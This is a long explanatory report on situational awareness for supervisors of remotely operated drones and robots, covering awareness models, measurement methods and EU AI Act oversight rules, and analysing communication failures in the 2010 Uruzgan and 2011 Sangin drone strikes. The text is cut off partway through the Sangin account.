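# Situational awareness for officers who oversee a remote machine through someone else's view

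## What a supervisor needs to know about a machine someone else operates

Police forces, armies and rescue services send drones and ground robots into places that people cannot reach safely or quickly. The operator is the person who drives the machine or works most directly with its automation. Other people depend on what the machine finds, and at least one of them is usually responsible for what it does. That person is often somewhere else and sees less than the operator does. They may have a copy of the video, a symbol on a map, or only a voice on the radio.

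A supervisor needs situational awareness, the usual term for noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. *Still Not Solved*, Rea and Seo's 2022 review of research on remotely driven robots, traces the term to aviation psychology, where it described a pilot's grasp of a flight. How much situational awareness a supervisor needs depends on the task.

### Who sees, who speaks and who can stop the machine

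The operator has the controls and usually the fullest display of the feed, which is the live video and data sent by the machine. A supervisor is anyone who must judge what the machine is doing and stop or redirect it if necessary. Some supervisors have their own stop control, but others can only speak to the operator. A commander is a supervisor with authority over the operator and the wider operation. A commander's order to halt is binding but slow, because the commander has to notice the trouble and describe it over a free channel, and the operator has to hear the order and act. If that takes five seconds, a drone flying at ten metres a second will have travelled fifty metres. A bystander watches the feed or works near the machine but has no authority over it, so may spot the decisive detail first and have no agreed way to report it.

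When a commander asks the operator for more information, the question distracts the person with the least attention to spare. Rea and Seo describe rescue and disaster robots that each need several specialised operators, and even experts struggle to avoid collisions.

Automation complicates this further. Under shared control, a person and automation, or two people, steer the same machine or camera at once. Under supervisory control, the automation acts while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Rea and Seo point out that an operator who picks a destination and lets the robot drive there gains time for other work, but must either keep track of the robot meanwhile or work out its situation afterwards. They also warn that operators can lose track of whether a robot moved on its own or because of a command. A commander has even more reason for doubt, because when a symbol on a map turns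 left, the commander may not know whether the operator or the software chose the turn, and so which of them to correct.

### Three levels, and what a team shares

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, set out the standard model of situational awareness in 1995, with three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Mott, Reardon and colleagues, in *You Have Time to Explore Over Here!*, illustrate the levels with a driver approaching a junction. The driver sees that the light has turned yellow (level 1), understands this as a warning to slow down (level 2), and realises that the car will probably enter the junction on red unless they brake (level 3).

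*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) found that all 14 systematic reviews it examined referred to Endsley's levels, but it also records the complaint that three levels oversimplify processes that overlap. People's expectations steer where they look, and what they see then changes their expectations. Some researchers go further and treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, tools and interfaces. That view suits a command post quite well, because the work there gets done without any one person knowing everything. Endsley's levels describe one person's awareness, so they remain the better tool for deciding whether a particular officer knew enough to stop a machine.

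The literature defines team awareness in two ways. Moens and colleagues describe it as the combined awareness of all the members. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's stricter definition, which requires each member to have the awareness that his or her own responsibilities demand. The second definition fits oversight better. Suppose an operator notices a child near a robot, but the commander, who is about to order the robot forward, does not. The team is aware of the child under the first definition but has failed under the second, because the commander needs that knowledge and does not have it.

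Shared awareness is narrower still. It is the overlap between what individual members know, and a team can do well with a small overlap if it includes the right things. Common ground also requires the people in a conversation to know that they all know something. If two officers see the same door on their screens, neither can safely just say "that door" until each knows that the other sees it. Experimenters have studied how a common picture affects common ground in rescue teams.

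### Why one camera shows too little

Most remote machines show their surroundings through a camera on the front, which gives the operator a first-person view. In *Human-Robot Interaction*, a NASA research summary, Sándor, Cross and Chang describe the result as a keyhole effect, because the operator looks at a large space through a small opening. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers one sixth of the circle around the machine. The rest of the room, and usually the machine's own body, lies outside the picture, so the operator has to piece the layout together from memory. Sándor and colleagues say this leads to more collisions, missed features of the environment and slower driving.

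A mirrored view, which copies the operator's display to someone else's screen, limits the supervisor to the same narrow view of the scene. The operator knows where the camera pointed a moment ago and where it will point next, because they chose both, but the supervisor sees the images without knowing the intention behind them.

There are several remedies. Sándor and colleagues describe one laboratory study in which three cameras showed the front half of the robot's body and an arrow over the video served as a driving aid. Another compared the first-person view alone with that view plus an outside view, which shows the machine in its surroundings from above or behind. But more cameras can also make matters worse. Rea and Seo note that people can attend to only so much at once, and hiding some data behind tabs lightens the load but makes the data slower to reach. A supervisor who is also running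 the rest of an operation has even less attention for extra windows.

### An invented example: the robot at the doorway

In this invented scene, a tracked robot drives itself down a corridor to a point the operator has chosen and stops at a half-open door. The operator's video shows a cable across the threshold and, past the edge of the door, the toe of a shoe. The commander sits in a vehicle outside with a schematic, which shows symbols instead of the camera picture. It shows the robot at the door, its planned route into the room, and two officers approaching the same room from the far side. A third officer, posted on the back stairs with no display and no authority over the robot, hears the operator say on the radio, "Robot's at the door, door's half open, no movement."

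| Viewer | Level 1: notices | Level 2: understands | Level 3: foresees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, on video | The door, the cable and the shoe; nothing outside the frame | Someone may be behind the door, and the cable could catch a track | What the robot will run into if it advances, provided the operator knows what the automation will do next |
| Commander, on the map | The robot's position and halt; nothing in the doorway | Where the robot stands in relation to the other officers, but not why it stopped | The robot and the two officers will meet in the room |
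| Third officer, by radio | Only what the sentence mentions | That the robot has reached the door; whether the room is safe remains a guess | Almost nothing, since the sentence gives no next step |

The commander has level 3 awareness of the meeting between the robot and the officers but lacks even level 1 awareness of the person behind the door. The operator is in the reverse position. Each viewer's awareness can therefore be at a high level for some facts and missing entirely for others, rather than at one level overall. Neither display shows what is on the other, so the commander and operator can combine what they see only by talking to each other.

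The radio message is accurate but still does harm, because "no movement" leaves out the shoe and the officer on the stairs may hear it as "clear". The operator could have said, "Someone's behind the door, I'm holding the robot here." That is about as short, and it gives a fact, part of its meaning and the next step, which is more than the commander learns about the doorway from the map. The officer on the stairs still cannot check it, and it holds only for the moment the operator speaks.

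### How researchers measure awareness and workload

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that buyers commonly require a system to maintain or improve situational awareness, but testers have no single standard way to measure it. In 2026, Moens and colleagues counted 38 measurement tools and recommended the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as current best practice.

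In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, asks questions at all three levels, and checks the answers against those of experts who know the full situation. In the doorway scene, the questions might be where the robot is, why it has stopped, and what it will do in the next ten seconds. Asking the operator and commander the same questions also measures their shared awareness, and Moens and colleagues cite evidence that shared awareness measured this way predicts how well a team performs.

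Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of cases. The figure rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Both figures depend on the assumption that the expected differences existed, so they measure usefulness more than accuracy. There is limited evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores. It is also hard to use outside a simulator, a problem that *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (2021) raises for road traffic and that would also apply to a police raid.

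Experimenters can instead ask questions while the task runs and time the replies. The best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method, detected the expected difference in only 64% of cases. People can look up the answer on their displays or postpone the question until they are less busy, so the score partly reflects workload.

Researchers can assess situational awareness without interrupting the work by recording what people say, either to each other or while thinking aloud, and sorting the remarks into categories such as reports of position, questions and predictions. This method suits radio traffic well, but silence is hard to interpret because a commander who asks nothing may understand everything or may not know that anything is wrong.

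Self-rating, in which people score their own awareness on a questionnaire after the task, is the easiest method and the least trustworthy. Moens and colleagues report that in most studies these scores had no significant correlation with the results of direct questioning, and they cite the argument that people are instead rating their confidence and workload. Success also affects the answers, so a commander whose operation ended well may report good awareness after having had very little. Nor can the outcome be used to measure awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

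Most of these methods come from work with people who are doing the task, and it is uncertain how well they work for people who watch. During the COVID-19 restrictions, Mott and colleagues had online participants watch a video of someone searching a simulated site while a simulated robot scouted ahead. Much like a supervisor with a mirrored view, the participants saw what the searcher saw and controlled nothing. Different sets of time displays were laid over the view. The video stopped early and participants answered questions about what they had seen. The displays did not convincingly improve their awareness. Mott and colleagues attribute this to the passive set-up and question whether such tests can measure an observer's awareness at all, but the displays may also just not have helped.

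Researchers usually also measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, with a questionnaire. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they then compare the six in all 15 pairs and choose which of each pair mattered more. The total score is the average of the six ratings, each weighted by the number of times the person chose it. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average.

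Situation awareness and workload are best measured together, because a display that adds information can also add work. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. The study tested operators, not commanders, whose workload comes largely from the rest of the operation. An experiment built around one machine may leave out that work.

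### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of July 2026), the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene or halt it through a stop button "or a similar procedure". For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing.

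Monitoring and interpreting correspond roughly to the first two levels of awareness, and a timely halt depends on the third. The article does not specify which view the overseer must have. A commander with a map and a radio could order a stop, but it is debatable whether an order relayed through an operator counts as a "similar procedure".

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

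## The 2010 Uruzgan airstrike: many people watching one drone

The AI Act excludes military systems, but one military operation left an unusually full record of people judging the same scene through different views. On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. A Predator drone had been following the vehicles for more than three and a half hours. The passengers were civilians, including shopkeepers, students, medical patients and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Most of the people who watched the drone's video, or heard someone describe it, took them for Taliban fighters.

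The Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft with little autonomy. A pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew it over a satellite link, a sensor operator in the next seat controlled its cameras, and an intelligence coordinator handled the crew's text messages. In this report's terms, these three were the operators.

Major General Timothy McHale led the US Army's investigation, which produced a file of more than 2,000 pages. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, describes the strike as the only armed-drone operation documented publicly in such detail. Most commentators have worked from the transcript of the crew's conversations. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's website, Geographical Imaginations, argues that this has led them to blame the crew too much. The essay draws on the whole file, including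 interviews with people elsewhere who were following the same vehicles.

### Six groups of people, six different views

A twelve-man US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod at about 3 am with Afghan soldiers and police. They had come to look for a bomb factory but could not begin the search until 6:15. While they waited, they overheard Taliban radio messages calling fighters together. At 4:54 the crew of a gunship overhead reported three vehicles to the north, five or six kilometres from the nearest troops.

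The team's air controller, who passed messages between the ground commander and the aircraft, answered almost at once that "those vehicles are bad". Holder points out that the only link between the vehicles and the radio messages was that they were in the same area. The gunship's sensors could not show who was in the vehicles, so its crew asked for the Predator. The Predator's pilot reported seeing the first vehicle at 5:09. The gunship left at 5:34 because it was short of fuel.

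From then on, each person following the vehicles had a different mix of pictures, speech and text, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| Viewer | Saw | Heard or read | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew, Nevada | The best copy of the video, usually zoomed in on the leading pick-up | The air controller by radio; analysts and operations centres by text chat | That the air controller had no video |
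| Video analysts, Florida | A poorer copy of the video, and a digital map | The crew's coordinator and Kandahar, by text chat | What the crew told the troops on the ground |
| Ground commander and air controller, Khod | Neither the vehicles nor the video | The Predator pilot by radio; intercepted Taliban messages | The analysts' view that the vehicles were leaving; Kandahar's plan to stop and search them |
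| Operations centre, Kandahar | The video on a large screen, with digital maps beside it | Text chat; the ground commander's reports | That the ground commander was about to order a strike |
| Operations centre, Bagram | The video on a wall screen | Staff briefings and radio traffic | In the colonel's case, that the vehicles had turned away |
| Helicopter crews | Their own low-resolution sight, once they were close | The air controller and the Predator pilot, by radio | That nobody had identified the heavy weapons mentioned in their radio traffic |

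The ground commander was a commander in the full sense because he directed the aircraft through the air controller. The analysts were bystanders whose job was to interpret the video for the Air Force, and they could not give the crew orders. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the lead analyst was a civilian contractor. She told McHale that she had to be completely sure of a judgement before offering it, partly because a complaint from the Air Force would go to her employer.

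### The ground commander had only a radio

Ground troops could receive an aircraft's video on a ruggedised laptop called ROVER (Remotely Operated Video Enhanced Receiver). Gregory (2015), in *Angry Eyes (1)*, treats it as standard equipment that the team lacked, and quotes a complaint that there was only one per base. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, the ground commander says he decided against bringing one because his team was moving on light all-terrain vehicles and because analysts could study the Predator's video in colour on a ten-foot screen. The accounts differ on the reason, but in both he had a radio and no video.

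What he gave up was of limited use. By 2010 troops could mount a ROVER on a vehicle or carry a smaller version, ROVER 5. Another air controller told the investigators that even the mounted version gave a scratchy, intermittent picture, because it needed a direct line of sight to the aircraft. The portable one needed flat, open ground, and its screen reflected like a mirror in sunlight.

However, a ROVER would also have given the team the text chat, and not having the chat was probably the greater loss. The analysts were writing there in their own words, but the ground commander heard from them only through the Predator pilot.

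The Predator crew did not know that the air controller had no video. At 5:13 the gunship's commander had asked him how his imagery was looking and received no reply. A pilot who thinks the listener is watching the same video can reasonably leave a lot out, but this controller was relying on every word. The two sides lacked common ground about something as basic as who could see the video.

### How "children" became "possible children"

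At 5:36 the analysts wrote in the chat that at least one child was near one of the two sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and was helping to load it. At 5:38 they reported two children. The coordinator read the messages aloud to the crew. The sensor operator swore and asked where the child was. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to identify children and slow to identify a rifle. Still at 5:38, the pilot radioed the air controller that the analysts were reporting a possible rifle and "two possible children".

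The analysts had called the rifle "possible" but had not used that word for the children, at least in the chat messages that a sergeant later read into McHale's record. The same sergeant maintained, however, that everything before the strike had been only possible. If the printout is right, the analysts were surer of the children than of the rifle, but the pilot's summary presented both sightings as equally doubtful.

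The pilot told McHale that the crew said "possible" when an analyst reported something the crew were not sure of themselves. This cautious wording hid a disagreement. The ground commander heard about one uncertain sighting, but one group of viewers had reported children and another had failed to find them. The crew could have said "Analysts report two children, we can't see them" just as quickly, and the commander could then have asked for another look.

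The report changed again two hours later, at 7:38, when the vehicles had halted for repairs and the pilot passed on a count of 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without asking the analysts, the sensor operator said they looked about twelve, and the pilot told the ground force "early teens". The analysts then agreed on "adolescents" and soon reduced the number of adolescents to one. The air controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous".

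Holder observes that only the words used to describe the scene changed during those two minutes. By the end, two children whose presence might have stopped a strike were being described as one potential fighter. The analysts' agreement makes it harder to blame only the crew, but it came after the crew had settled on an age, so it is weak evidence that the analysts would have settled on the same age alone.

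Other reports became more alarming as people passed them on. At 5:40 the analysts wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of an SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the pick-up as people got into the vehicles, and a minute later the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". Nobody can now tell whether the two messages described the same moment.

The request for helicopters also changed. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an informal precaution that brings aircraft close in case fighting starts. The helicopter crews received it as a "TIC", or "troops in contact", which means soldiers are already exchanging fire. As they set off, one of them radioed that they were responding to trucks with heavy weapons. Nobody had identified such weapons on the vehicles, and the source of the phrase remains unclear. The crews therefore took off believing that men they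 knew were about to be overrun.

### The warning that stopped in Nevada

The vehicles were heading roughly south, towards Khod, until shortly before 7 am, when two fighter jets flew over and the drivers turned west. The ground commander believed that the noise had alerted them, though Gregory considers the timing a coincidence. At 7:08 the people on the ground still had two explanations in mind. The air controller told the Predator pilot that the vehicles were either trying to flank the troops or going west to avoid contact, and the pilot could not tell which.

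The lead analyst was following the vehicles on a digital map as well as on video. At 7:10 she and a colleague decided that the vehicles were leaving, and she wrote to the crew that it "looks like they are evading the area". The coordinator replied that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She wrote back that they were "too far away from blue forces [coalition troops] to be flanking". The coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them.

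At 7:16 the air controller asked for the vehicles' position and direction, which was an obvious chance to pass on what she had written. The pilot said only that the vehicles were coming to a valley and that it would soon be clear whether they were turning south. Three minutes later the coordinator suggested over the crew's intercom that the people in the vehicles might have called off an attack, but did not say that the analysts thought they were leaving. The pilot asked if the vehicles were turning south, the coordinator agreed, and the pilot reported to the ground that the road was trending south.

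The crew never radioed the analysts' assessment to the air controller. The analysts could not speak to the controller or hear what the crew told him, so they had no way to know that their warning had got no further than Nevada. Geographical Imaginations reports that they were astonished when the first missile hit.

The pilot defended the omission, saying that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was the most conservative call because it kept the troops safe. One of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, objected that "conservative" meant holding fire. A separate Air Force inquiry under Brigadier General Robert Otto sided with the pilot, who had passed on the vehicles' positions and left the ground commander to decide what their movement meant. This defence is weak because the ground commander lacked information he needed to decide. The analysts were responsible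 for interpreting the video but could reach him only through the crew, and he decided without knowing that they disagreed.

### A colonel and a lawyer watch the same video

The colonel at Bagram, two levels above the ground commander, was on his fourth tour in Afghanistan. A night-shift officer had telephoned him early that morning, and some time later he walked into the operations centre and asked whether anyone had bombed the vehicles yet. He saw vehicles moving along an empty road on the wall screen and concluded that they were closing on Khod, reasoning that they must have got closer since the call.

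The colonel did not look at a map. An icon in the lower left corner of the video showed the direction of movement, and an investigator later pointed out to him that the vehicles had been heading southwest, away from the village. He admitted he had missed it. By the investigators' figures, the vehicles were about 5.5 km from the troops when the gunship crew found them and 15 km away when the helicopters struck. Holder puts the final distance from the village at 21 km.

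At 8:20 the colonel telephoned Kandahar. He gave no direct order, but the battalion commander there understood that he wanted an airstrike.

A military lawyer had reached the Kandahar operations centre shortly after 8 am. He had arrived in Afghanistan only that January and had little experience of targeting. He read the chat, watched the video and asked for the straight-line distance between the vehicles and the troops, which a sergeant measured on a digital map as 12.8 km. He saw no hostile act and no sign of hostile intent. Because the video was poor, he reasoned that any child an analyst could recognise on it must be quite young. He thought a few rifles proved little in a country where, as he put it, everybody had a weapon. He recommended a show of force instead of an attack. However, he also later told the investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

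The way a tracking camera shows movement helps explain the colonel's mistake. The sensor operator keeps the target near the middle of the picture, so a truck driving towards the troops looks much like one driving away from them. The lawyer avoided the mistake by asking a question that no one could answer from the picture.

The ground commander thought the vehicles could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, an air-support officer at Kandahar thought 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours. To cover even the straight-line distance of 12.8 km in 20 minutes, the vehicles would have had to average 38 km/h. Earlier that morning they had rarely exceeded 16 km/h, and although they had since sped up, the track through the mountains was winding. The ground commander's estimate was a failure at Endsley's third level, projection, and somebody could have corrected it with the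 numbers already available.

### The last half hour

The battalion commander at Kandahar accepted his lawyer's advice. He agreed to another unit's offer to send Apache helicopters to force the vehicles to stop, so that soldiers could search them and question the passengers. The ground commander knew nothing about this.

Meanwhile, the situation looked increasingly dangerous to him. Intercepted messages referred to fighters gathering. He heard from his checkpoints that women and children were leaving their villages, which he took as a sign that an attack was near, and he could hear heavy machine guns to the south. He now believed the three vehicles were coming to complete an encirclement.

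Kandahar had no quick way to reach the ground commander. An officer there thought the team had switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. If so, someone at Kandahar had to write to the Predator crew in the chat, the pilot had to radio the air controller, and the ground commander then had to turn on a satellite phone. Accounts differ on whether the commander told Kandahar about the attack beforehand. He testified that between 8:20 and 8:30 he reported that he was about to clear the helicopters to attack. The investigators could not check this because the records they had of his reports stopped before 7 am. The officer on duty at Kandahar insisted that they would have stopped the attack had they known.

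The helicopter crews did not have the Predator's video feed. They kept their distance to avoid alerting the people in the vehicles, and their own sights were poor. Gregory notes that they therefore relied on what the Predator crew told them. The air controller cleared them to attack under a procedure used when the controller can see neither the target nor the attacking aircraft. For the final run, someone typed "KILLCHAIN" into the main chat room, the signal for everyone else to stop writing. This kept the Predator crew from being distracted, but it also discouraged the analysts from raising late objections.

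The helicopters attacked at 8:46 and destroyed all three vehicles. One helicopter crew stopped firing when it saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Within six minutes someone watching reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone reported children. Survivors did not try to run. Over the morning the drone crew and analysts believed they had confirmed three weapons, but the passengers had none.

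A glimpse of clothing revealed what hours of video had not. Through the night the Predator's camera had worked in infrared, which shows heat but not colour. The sensor operator could use the colour camera after sunrise but often switched back to infrared. For most of the drive the picture covered only the leading pick-up and part of the vehicle behind it. The people crammed into the open back of the pick-up were all male, while the women and children were inside the other two vehicles. This was the keyhole effect on a large scale, since everyone with a copy of the video had the same narrow view.

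### What the investigators found

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) divides the blame. The ground commander was patient for several hours but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. The Predator crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The command posts at Kandahar and Bagram failed to analyse the situation and to give the ground commander the evidence that he was not facing a threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones.

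McHale found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when troops may use force, but had violated the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive on limiting civilian casualties. Holder sees the finding on the rules as central to the problem, arguing that the people involved spent the morning looking for what the rules required for a strike (weapons, adult males and "tactical" movement) and never seriously asked who the passengers were. Holder acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case, but it explains why the crew and the air controller spent more effort on a child's age than on why a Taliban force would bring a child.

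The Air Force was more forgiving of its own crew. In its first public response, the US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff's admission that mistakes had been made and noted that its drone had not fired. Otto's inquiry later accepted that the crew's faulty communication had made the information about the adolescents less clear, but did not find that the crew had been improperly eager to attack. McHale's team had counted 19 passages in the transcript that suggested the crew was predisposed to confirm the target, and 13 in which the crew altered the analysts' assessments. The squadron's commanding officer replied that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived. Geographical Imaginations finds merit in both accounts, and the sequence of events supports this, since the crew took over a suspicion from the ground and then strengthened it.

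The number of dead remains unsettled. The military's inquiries counted 15 or 16, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. The US Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths and publicly stated that up to 23 people were killed and 12 injured. The payments make the elders' figure hard to dismiss, although they are not a forensic count.

### Which causes mattered most

Giving the ground commander the video may help less than expected. The Predator crew had the best picture and was among the most convinced that the vehicles were hostile. The colonel had the video and misread it. The battalion commander at Kandahar told Gregory that his own copy was scratchy too, and that both his centre and the ground commander tended to rely on the written interpretation that came with it. A year later, at Sangin, commanders who had the video approved a strike that killed Americans. The Los Angeles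 Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* warns that video can prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing.

Expectation explains more, because the air controller had judged the vehicles hostile before the Predator arrived, and after that almost any observation could support the judgement. When the crew could see no weapons, they supposed the men had hidden them. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayer, the crew took it as Taliban behaviour. The lead analyst also found it suspicious, because she had been taught in training that fighters pray before an attack. When the vehicles turned away, this was interpreted as flanking. When asked what the travellers could have done to prevent the strike, the air controller said they could have gone north.

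The expectation had a reasonable origin, which makes it more worrying for anyone designing oversight. The team was in Taliban country and had intercepted calls to attack. But the crew and the ground commander kept confirming each other. The commander used the intercepts to interpret the pilot's descriptions, and the pilot used what the air controller said about the intercepts to interpret the video. Each could take the other's agreement as independent support, even though much of it reflected their own suspicion.

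Inexperience accounts for the silence from Kandahar during the night. The officer in charge of the shift had been in the post for three weeks with little training, and his three most senior colleagues were asleep. He watched the video and acknowledged the ground commander's reports but woke nobody. The operations log has no entry for about two hours after 5:36. The ground commander told McHale that on an earlier tour, the officer in that post would have called him to talk through the situation. But inexperience does not explain the misreadings, because the colonel and the ground commander were veterans and the lawyer was a newcomer.

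The colonel's badly informed call did put pressure on the officers at Kandahar, but they answered it with a plan to stop and search the vehicles. Nothing in the testimony shows that the call reached the ground commander, who already had the authority to order the strike and believed he was about to be surrounded. The higher command posts failed mainly by not telling him what he needed to know. Before the helicopters attacked, officers at Kandahar had the distance, a legal opinion and a less violent plan, all of which he needed.

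Expectation therefore looks like the main cause. The broken relay seems nearly as important, because it kept the ground commander from receiving the two reports most likely to make him doubt his belief.

### What still applies

Some of the conditions have changed since the strike. The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 in favour of the larger Reaper, which has better sensors. After the strike, McHale recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed. By 2012, US Army guidance also included a warning that a word like "flanking" can introduce an unfounded assumption about intent.

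Even with better cameras and vocabulary, disagreements still sometimes fail to reach the person deciding. According to military documents in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2* (2023), personnel disagreed about how many people were in the target vehicle in a US strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018. Reviewers established only after the strike that a woman and a child had got in. The inquiry concluded that staff must brief any discrepancy, whenever it arises. The Intercept (2021) reported that officials again cited confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and members of his family.

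People controlled the Predator and interpreted its video, so the Uruzgan strike offers no evidence about how supervisors cope with a machine that chooses its own route or labels what it sees. The relay problem still applies to such machines, because it arises whenever one person must act on another's account of a picture. An officer in that position can ask who made an observation, how sure that person was, and whether anyone watching disagrees. At Khod, the ground commander could not read the chat room that would have shown whether anyone disagreed.

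## The 2011 Sangin airstrike: commanders who had the video

On 6 April 2011, near the town of Sangin in Helmand province, a missile from a Predator drone killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith, a Marine, and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic. The Marine officers who approved this strike on their own men had the drone's video in front of them, unlike the ground commander in Uruzgan just over a year earlier, who ordered a strike on vehicles he could not see. *U.S. deaths in drone strike due to miscommunication, report says* (Zucchino and Cloud, 2011) described the Sangin strike as the first known case of an unmanned aircraft killing troops on its own side.

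As in Uruzgan, the drone had little autonomy. A pilot in Nevada flew it, another crew member worked the cameras, and people did all the interpreting. People in three other places also had the video feed. At an air base in California, a mission intelligence coordinator supervised a trainee whose job was to pass information to the crew. In Indiana, an Air National Guard analyst watched for mistakes. At Patrol Base Alcatraz, 12 miles from the fighting, a captain and a gunnery sergeant watched while they talked to the drone crew and to the platoon. The captain was the commander, since the crew would fire only on an order from Alcatraz.

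Lieutenant Christopher Huff, who led the platoon, was 24 and on his first combat tour. He communicated with Alcatraz by radio, and the press accounts do not mention him having a screen.

### From the first shots to the missile

Marine Colonel Randy Newman led the Pentagon's investigation and wrote a 381-page report. Most of this timeline comes from the Los Angeles Times, which obtained a redacted copy of the report and interviewed officers involved in the case.

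| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:20 | The platoon leaves Alcatraz in four armoured trucks to search a heavily mined road |
| 8:20 | The platoon reports gunfire, and Alcatraz requests air support |
| About 8:27 | The Predator arrives overhead |
| 8:41 | The pilot reports muzzle flashes from three men lying in a poppy field; 31 seconds later, Alcatraz tells the crew to prepare to fire if the men can be confirmed as hostile |
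| 8:49 | The gunnery sergeant authorises the strike, using the captain's call sign |
| 8:51 | The missile hits |

Before the shooting began, Huff had sent seven men, including Smith and Rast, about 50 yards west of the road to guard against an ambush. Walls and other obstacles forced them farther out. They came under fire, probably from buildings another 200 yards to the west, and shot back. The three figures the pilot saw were among these seven men.

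### The platoon's reported positions

The officers at Alcatraz asked where the Marines were. Huff answered that his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it, but some were more than 200 yards away. Sergeant Jared Hammonds, who was with the group in the field, had yelled its coordinates into the radio when the shooting started. But Huff told investigators he had not known that some of his men were so far out, and Newman criticised two sergeants for radio reports that misled him.

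This error mattered because Alcatraz used the answer to judge whether the men were hostile. The order at 8:41 required someone to confirm that they were, and the only check the newspaper describes between then and the authorisation is that the captain radioed Huff again about the platoon's positions. If every Marine was within 50 yards of the road, three armed men in a field 200 yards away had to be insurgents. That conclusion was hard to correct from the video, which showed the men as fuzzy blobs on a small black-and-white screen.

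The men in the field knew who they were but did not know where the missile was going. The captain had told Huff that the Predator was ready to strike near "Building 58", a number on the military map. Huff warned his men to get down, and Hammonds had a corporal look for the building. They assumed it was the suspected Taliban position to the west. The missile was already on its 17-second flight when the corporal found Building 58 on the map, behind them, and shouted that it was the wrong building. A display that marks the target on both the video and the map might have exposed the mismatch earlier, but only if someone in the field could see it or hear it described.

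Accounts of Smith's last moments differ. Pentagon officials told Smith's father that his son had stayed out of a nearby canal to make sure the missile hit the insurgents. Hammonds remembered shouting at Smith and Rast to hurry to cover.

### The analyst's messages stopped in California

The analyst in Indiana saw the three men and the flashes too. He first typed "3 friendlies in FOV", meaning three people on the American side were in the camera's field of view. A second later he added that they were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He then wrote "Disregard", then "Not friendlies", and then that he could not tell who they were. He remained certain about the direction of the shots.

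These messages were easy to misread. "Disregard" came after both the message about direction and the one about friendlies, so a hurried reader could have thought it cancelled both. He had also quickly given three answers about the men's identity, which probably made him seem less reliable. He would have done better to separate the two points, for example by writing "Identity unknown. Still certain they are firing west."

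The trainee in California evidently understood that the analyst stood by the direction, because the two then argued about it. The trainee and the coordinator both thought the men were firing east, at the convoy. The trainee asked the analyst to "double check" his coordinates and did not tell the drone crew about the disagreement. They seem to have thought they should settle it among themselves first. That would be sensible for a routine intelligence report, but here it kept the pilot from learning that anyone disagreed with him.

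The analyst could not hear the radio traffic, so he had no way to know that a strike was close or how urgent the argument was. Khan (2011), in *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike*, reported that after an earlier mistaken strike the Air Force had begun installing equipment that let analysts speak directly to pilots, but the Indiana base did not have it yet. So the analyst was debating a detail with a colleague while the pilot prepared to fire. Zucchino and Cloud report that neither the pilot nor the Marine commanders heard his assessment.

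### How the pilot saw the opposite

The pilot was cautious at first. When the three figures appeared, he told his crew to wait because they might be animals. Seconds later he saw the flashes and said, "There they are." Alcatraz had asked the crew to look for Marines along the road and insurgents to the west of it, and the pilot had now found armed men to the west.

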